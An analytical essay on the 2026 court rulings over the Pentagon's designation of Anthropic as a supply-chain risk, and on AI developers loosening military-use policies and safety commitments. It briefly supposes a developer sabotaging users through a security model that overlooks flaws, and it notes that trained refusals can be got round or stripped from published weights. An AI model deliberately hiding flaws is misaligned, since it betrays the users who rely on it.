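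Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, and filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. This uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin allowed, but a much weaker reason to call an American company an adversary.

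### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded for the majority that Anthropic fell within section 4713 because of how it trains Claude. That section applies when there is a risk that someone could "manipulate" the way a product is built or runs, and thereby disrupt one of its functions or deny it to users. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit found that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. On the majority's reading, a developer that builds a refusal into its model is manipulating the model so as to deny a function.

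Anthropic's reasons did not affect the majority's analysis. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that the company had "noble intentions" but holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority also relied on a dispute about a military operation. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor, about how Anthropic's technology had contributed. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Lin, in the other court, had found it undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to the use. The majority thought the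 Pentagon's uncertainty was reasonable, while Lin emphasised that Anthropic had not tried to stop anything.

Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". This was a good answer about the current version of Claude, so future versions mattered. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour again each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the government was still worried that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

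This part of the ruling is persuasive, at least about a military that wants to keep using the best models. A customer that depends on regular new versions also depends on the developer's future decisions about what those versions will refuse. Lin answered that the Pentagon can test a new version and decline it. Testing would catch obvious refusals, but it can't cover every order a commander might give. However, this dependence exists with every developer. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

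Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon could take the less intrusive step of ending its own business with the company. The majority thought Hegseth was entitled to "a clean break" because officials would otherwise have had to examine every use of Claude by each of the department's main contractors.

The majority's argument is probably stronger on this point. If the Pentagon ended only its own contract, Claude would remain in software that contractors supplied. The ordinary procurement rule that Lin cited restricts subcontracts with excluded companies, but it applies only after the government has suspended, debarred or otherwise excluded a company through separate procedures. It also exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the standard version of Claude.

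The majority was less convincing about notice. The Pentagon had claimed that the matter was too urgent to warn Anthropic in advance. It sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June the Pentagon confirmed its decision. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the company then filed another petition to cover the June decision, which the court joined to the first. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had now made its case and lost, so an earlier hearing would not have helped. But Hegseth had already publicly called his decision final, and an official who has done that is less likely to change his mind than one who hasn't yet decided.

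### Why the majority saw no retaliation

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy about AI safety is protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal link between the speech and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the judges relied mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still awarded it a contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted against the company only after he rejected the contract term.

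The judges treated that rejection as a business decision. They wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual" and that the First Amendment did not require the Pentagon to continue a relationship it considered dangerous. They gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because his post also complained at length that Anthropic would not allow every lawful use.

The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not provoke the exclusion. But in his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the term and publicly criticized the government. Either could have caused what happened the next day, and the timeline can't show which did. Michael's complaints about the press are also difficult to explain as a disagreement over contract terms.

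The majority's two main conclusions are also in tension. It found a supply chain risk because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, but it rejected the retaliation claim because Anthropic had refused to sign a contract term. Signing the term would not by itself have changed how Claude was trained. OpenAI and Google accepted versions of the term and also train their models to refuse some requests. The majority could reply that a company unwilling to accept a use in a contract is more likely to train its next model to refuse it. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about Anthropic's intentions, which the majority had held were irrelevant to the statute.

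### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under section 4713. She argued that "manipulate", read alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", means an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. In her view, Congress had not written the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had said at the hearing she saw no evidence of maliciousness by the company.

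Courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list this way. Otherwise "manipulate" would cover nearly everything else on the list, and Congress would have had little reason to include the other words. In the majority's favor, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, and it wrote "any person" in 2018 although the older statute said "an adversary". Those choices suggest that Congress wanted the newer law to reach further, though perhaps not as far as a refusal that the developer discloses in advance.

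Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated itself. Since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, a secretary could make the same basic finding about any of them. He would still have to show that an exclusion was necessary and that milder measures would not work, but the majority accepted Hegseth's brief reasoning on both points. Henderson did not need to decide whether the exclusion was retaliation, because she thought the statute did not authorise it.

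### How both rulings can stand

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Government actions under review | The president's order, Hegseth's ban on commerce and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Does the statute require hostile conduct? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
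| Was notice afterwards enough? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | Set aside | Upheld |

The rulings are compatible on the statutes, because an open refusal can be covered by a broad law about anyone who manipulates a product without being covered by a narrower one about adversaries. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition.

The courts' statements about motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and the government defended each largely with Michael's memo, so it seems unlikely that he retaliated in one and not in the other. One of the courts has probably misjudged his reasons. They were reviewing different actions, though, so in theory the Pentagon could have excluded Claude for contractual reasons while the president's order and the ban on commerce were retaliation.

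In practice the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business, so civilian agencies may buy Claude and defence contractors may use it in work for other customers.

### The rehearing petition and the appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with Anthropic's reading of the statute. He objects that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and thinks Congress's statements show it had other threats in mind.

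The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts rehear very few of the cases they are asked to. But Henderson's dissent and the number of companies the ruling could affect make this case a stronger candidate than most.

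The government appealed against Lin's temporary order on 2 April. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the temporary order, so the government would now have to challenge the judgment. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both rulings could face years of appeals.

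### The question neither court reached

Neither court decided whether the government may force a developer to supply a model without its conditions. Hegseth threatened to do so under the Defense Production Act but never did, and Lin mentioned the threat only because it undermined his claim that Anthropic was dangerous. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing Anthropic's exclusion, which is the opposite of forcing it to supply a model. The court said the Pentagon need not continue a relationship with Anthropic, but that does not settle whether Anthropic could have ended the relationship first.

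The phase-out came closest to raising the question. Hegseth announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful. Anthropic pointed out to the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was demanding its product while forbidding contractors to use it. Because Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, no judge had to decide whether the government could have forced it to keep providing its services.

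The courts also left open whether a use condition is itself a form of speech. Lin held that the First Amendment protected Anthropic when it explained its limits and the moral reasons for them, but she did not hold that it protected the limits themselves. She did not rule on the company's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. Neither ruling would therefore give much support to a free speech defence by a developer ordered to remove its conditions.

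### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told Lin that it could lose far more than its Pentagon agreement if all the government's measures took effect. It estimated that revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had told it they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

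These estimates come from a litigant, and most of the harm did not happen because Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month. The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin thought this growth showed little, since her order was protecting the company by then. But the section 4713 designation remained in force during those months, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. It does not show whether Anthropic could have survived a boycott by every company that supplies the military, and a smaller developer might not have lasted until the first court order.

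TechNet (2026) and other trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that companies besides Anthropic also faced significant compliance burdens. In a brief to Lin, associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said that some of their members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government because they had built them with Claude's help.

Meanwhile, the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced that it would offer the model to selected organisations to defend software against attack. It briefed senior officials and gave government partners access, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration at the White House. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model. The National Security Agency is part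 of the Department of War, so one part of the department was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model while the department's lawyers were defending the company's exclusion.

Lin thought that no government would behave this way if it really feared sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that a refusal matters more in combat, where it could get people killed, than in a search for software flaws, where it wastes some time. That would explain why officials worried about Anthropic's conditions in combat but not in security work. It doesn't explain the fear of sabotage, because a developer that wanted to harm the government could do so effectively with a security model that overlooked certain flaws.

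## How developers have changed their own policies and commitments

Anthropic went to court over two conditions it refused to drop. Developers have loosened many other conditions without an order or a lawsuit, usually by publishing a new version of a policy. Since January 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic have each relaxed a limit on military or intelligence work. Anthropic has also withdrawn most of a promise to pause training when its safeguards fell behind its models.

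### Limits on military work and surveillance

| Change | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No use of the service to "develop or use weapons" | Clarity |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The general usage policy | The same policy, but selected agencies may analyse foreign intelligence | The missions and legal powers of governments |
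| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare or espionage uses of Llama | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors | American security and leadership in AI |
| Google, February 2025 | A list of four "Applications we will not pursue", including weapons and some surveillance | No list, and a promise to weigh benefits against risks | Global competition and national security |

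Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named military uses as an example, according to The Intercept (2024). Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quotes the changelog, where OpenAI said the update was meant "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". A spokesperson quoted by Verdict said OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the word "military" left it unclear whether the policy allowed such work.

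An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem. OpenAI instead deleted the whole category, which also allowed logistics, planning and intelligence work, a large part of what an army does. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to improve defences against drones. OpenAI didn't say that any government had demanded the change. It had one Pentagon project and could hope for more, so the most likely reason is sales.

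Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into contracts. In 2024, *Expanding access to Claude for government* gave examples of the foreign intelligence work it would allow, such as exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military action. It said the bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons would remain. By January 2026, however, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations. Perhaps Anthropic doesn't consider an authorised military attack malicious, but few readers of the announcement would have expected that.

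In November 2026 Anthropic's general policy still forbade other customers from working on targeting software, battlefield management and predictive policing. Most of the loosening therefore does not appear in the published versions.

Meta also kept its general ban on military use of Llama when it made an exception for American defence and intelligence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the exception and argued that wide use of American open models would help the US compete with China. Meta later extended the exception to several allied countries.

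Google's pledge had come from pressure inside the company. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens of employees resigned after the petition against Project Maven. Google then promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

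In *Responsible AI*, the blog post that accompanied the new principles, Manyika and Hassabis (2025) described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it. They didn't mention that Google had removed the list, as three senators complained in Office of Senator Markey's *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025). Google now promises to assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Outsiders can hardly check this assessment, though they could check whether Google had built a weapon.

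It is unclear why Google acted when it did. Fortune (2025) notes that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck) reports that a Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions from the *Washington Post*. Google may have wanted to please the new administration, but it also had a commercial reason that predated the election, because it had won a share of the Pentagon's cloud programme in 2022.

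### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments first published in September 2023, originally linked dangerous abilities to required safeguards. For example, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger protection against misuse and theft for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

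If the company couldn't provide the required safeguards at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model of similar or greater ability "until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", its name for the stronger protection against theft.

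Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company moved its more demanding safeguards into the second group, as recommendations. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, it commits to delaying development in only two situations:

- It has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model".
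- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, while Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Neither commitment would apply if several companies were closely matched and some had poor safeguards, which is perhaps the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

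Anthropic's main argument is that a careful developer can't make the world safe by pausing on its own. If it paused, less careful competitors would set the pace of development, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic (2026) also found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the highest safeguards might be impossible without government help, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

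These arguments are serious, but the old policy had already addressed the main one. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to publicly acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the general promise before it needed the exception.

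People disagree about how firm Anthropic's promise to pause was. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. An earlier LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, argued that the policy "neither strictly requires pausing" nor would make the company pause in practice. The wording of version 2.2 was clear enough, but Anthropic's chief executive and another officer decided whether the safeguards were adequate.

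Some Anthropic employees evidently presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as binding. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that staff had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing them, but that procedure let the company release itself, so it offered little protection to anyone who had relied on the commitments.

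The earlier revisions also made some requirements easier to meet. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025 it widened the group of insiders that its stronger security standard did not have to stop, and it began applying that standard to a model the same month. It gave technical reasons for both changes, and it has also added requirements, including detailed public risk reports. Still, a rule doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer can revise it shortly before it applies.

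Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, which made some people suspect government pressure. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reports that it isn't clear whether the two were related. A direct link is unlikely. Hegseth wanted the company to drop limits on how the Pentagon used Claude, and a promise about training didn't restrict that use. Anthropic also released a safety roadmap and a risk report with the new policy, and it could hardly have written all three in a day. The government probably influenced the change indirectly, by not requiring competitors to follow the same rules.

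Other developers had made similar allowances. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. If each developer's promise depends on what the others do, one careless company can give all the others a reason to drop theirs.

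### Where government pressure is visible

Anthropic made the clearest concession under government pressure when it privately agreed to drop all but two of its usage restrictions for the Pentagon. The public learned how much it had conceded mainly because the later dispute went to court. In February 2026, OpenAI accepted an any-lawful-use term, also after a specific demand, though it was competing for the work at the same time.

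None of the changes to published policies can be traced to a demand of that kind. Competition or sales explain most of them at least as well. But government pressure and commercial motives are harder to separate when the government is the customer. An agency with a large budget doesn't have to threaten a developer that can already see which clause is losing it contracts.

Developers don't always give in to pressure. In 2025 Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described complaints from law enforcement agencies that Anthropic's limits on surveillance were hindering their work. More than a year later, Anthropic's general policy still barred using Claude to decide whom to investigate or arrest, even though the government had tried in early 2026 to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. Individual agencies may have negotiated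 exceptions.

### Four ways to hold a condition

A developer can write a condition into a contract, monitor how customers use its service, train the model to refuse, or decline to supply the model. How well each works depends on where the model runs.

| Method | Developer's own servers | Government's systems | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The developer can cut off a customer that breaks it | The developer must learn of the breach, then sue or withhold later models | The developer may never learn who broke it |
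| Monitoring | It works if the developer may examine requests | It works only if the government shares the results | The developer can see nothing |
| Trained refusals | They work until users find a way round them | They work until users find a way round them or the government retrains the model | Anyone with modest skill can remove them |
| Refusal to supply | It takes effect at once | It affects only later versions | It comes too late |

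The commercial version of Claude combines the first three. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither monitor how Claude was used on the Pentagon's systems nor intervene. The contract was therefore the only limit there on uses that Claude's training didn't prevent.

Trained refusals were poorly suited to Anthropic's two conditions. A model can recognise and refuse a request for instructions to make nerve gas, but mass surveillance consists of many requests that each look ordinary, such as matching two lists of names or summarising a phone's movements. The model usually can't tell whether an analyst has a warrant or whether a thousand colleagues are asking for the same thing. A developer would need to monitor many requests together to notice the pattern, and Anthropic couldn't do that on the Pentagon's systems.

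A developer that enforces its conditions through the model itself also takes on a legal risk. Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models helped it in the San Francisco case, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. At least under that ruling, such training gives the government better grounds for excluding a developer. A condition set only in writing is legally safer for the developer but does less to stop the use.

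Refusing to supply a model is the only method that doesn't depend on watching the customer, and it works best before delivery. A developer with doubts about a use would do better to settle them before handing over the model than to rely on the contract afterwards. But an order under the Defense Production Act would take away the developer's freedom to refuse.

### Llama and the limits of a licence

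A contract term can do little once anyone can download a model, as Meta's licence for Llama shows. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. The adapted model, ChatBIT, was trained on about 100,000 military dialogues to answer questions and help with intelligence work. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy.

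The licence let Meta terminate a user's rights and require the user to delete the model. But Meta couldn't check whether a Chinese military laboratory had deleted anything, and the laboratory had little reason to fear a lawsuit in California. Meta learned of the project because the researchers had published a paper. A team that kept its work secret could have done the same thing without anyone noticing.

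ChatBIT may have had little military value. Meta called the underlying model outdated, and the researchers gave few details of their tests. The case is better evidence of how easily a state can ignore a licence than of what China gained by doing so.

Meta announced its exception for the US government three days after the Reuters report. The Pentagon and its contractors could already download Llama, but American contractors have lawyers who read licences, and American courts enforce them. The ban had therefore mainly restrained users Meta was willing to serve. The US government also wouldn't need to compel a developer to hand over a model with published weights, because it could download them.

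### Whom the company answers to

Some developers have adopted unusual corporate structures to protect their long-term commitments from investors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This duty helps them justify turning down a profitable contract if a shareholder complains.

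Public benefit corporation status gives the public very little protection. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally at least 2 percent, can sue to enforce the duty that comes with the status. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024, CNBC later reported.

Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a majority of the board. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

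The trust also has no veto over the Responsible Scaling Policy. Versions 2.2 and 3.4 both let the board approve changes after consulting the trust. When Anthropic narrowed the promise to pause, the trustees could have objected and later replaced directors they had chosen, but the policy didn't require their agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a friendly reviewer, but reviewers can only criticise.

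When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about 26 percent of the business and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. As a condition of not opposing the plan, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that the directors would consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, and that a safety committee of the foundation could stop a model's release. An attorney general could sue OpenAI for breaking these commitments, whereas no public official has a similar agreement with Anthropic about its trust.

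Still, four months later OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's demand that its models be available for all lawful uses. The foundation's powers are meant mainly to block the release of unsafe models, even when investors want to release them. A board could sincerely believe that working with the military served its mission.

None of these structures would excuse a developer from obeying a valid government order. A Delaware corporation can pursue only lawful purposes, whatever its charter says about benefiting humanity, and if trustees replaced the whole board, the new directors would face the same order. The structures matter more before an order exists, when they can influence whether a company gives in to a threat, negotiates or goes to court. Most of the concessions so far have come at that stage.

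### Laws that make safety frameworks binding

A statute can stop a company from quietly abandoning its own promise. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as examples of rules that began to require developers to write frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used a very large amount of computing to train a model. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

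California's SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one, but the developer still decides most of what to promise. It could replace a firm commitment with a vague one and comply by explaining why. Anthropic has also divided its commitments between a compliance framework for SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. California could enforce the framework more easily than the policy, so the law may do little to hold a developer to its most ambitious promises.

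SB 53 also avoids conflict with the federal government by excluding risks from lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. It would therefore rarely obstruct an agency that wanted an any-lawful-use term.

New York passed a similar law in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027. It has higher maximum fines for repeated violations and a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents.

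The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever they have promised in their own frameworks. The code of practice describes one way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

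An American government can't repeal European law, so in principle this protection could survive a change in US policy. But the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer could also supply a separate model to the Pentagon and keep its European model within the rules. The EU's export controls on execution drugs were more useful to a supplier that wanted to refuse, because they restricted sales for the disputed use.

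| Protection | Who can enforce it | Whether the company can weaken it | Effect of a valid US federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published policy | Normally nobody outside the company | Yes, by revising it | The company must obey the order |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Yes, with shareholders' approval | The company must obey the order |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, by choosing directors | Only with a large majority of shareholders | The company must obey the order |
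| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation and two state attorneys general | Not freely, because of its commitments to the states | The company must obey the order |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | It can rewrite its framework but not the law | The order prevails over the state law |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | It can rewrite its framework but not the law | The Act still applies in the EU, with its military exclusion |

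Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the US Constitution. The Defense Production Act's protection from liability covers penalties as well as damages. If the federal government validly ordered a developer to supply a model in a way that broke its published framework, California probably couldn't fine the developer for obeying.

State laws could still help developers resist informal pressure. If a developer had promised in its framework to test every new model for certain dangers, it could tell an official who wanted it to skip the tests that doing so would be illegal. The official would then have to find legal authority for the demand or persuade the developer to change the framework publicly.

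### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The federal government has tried to remove even this limited protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the provision. Republican leaders tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year.

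On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress replace many state rules with a national standard.

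An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The task force would have to persuade a court that a law such as SB 53 conflicts with federal law or violates the Constitution, for example by burdening trade between states. That may be difficult, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and doesn't apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. In July 2026 Anthropic still listed SB 53 among the laws whose requirements it was addressing.

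Congress could override SB 53 much more easily than the president could. If it did so without setting a federal standard, developers could keep their published safety frameworks, but California could no longer enforce them. A federal law could instead require every developer to meet the same standard. That would address Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause, because its American competitors would have to pause too.
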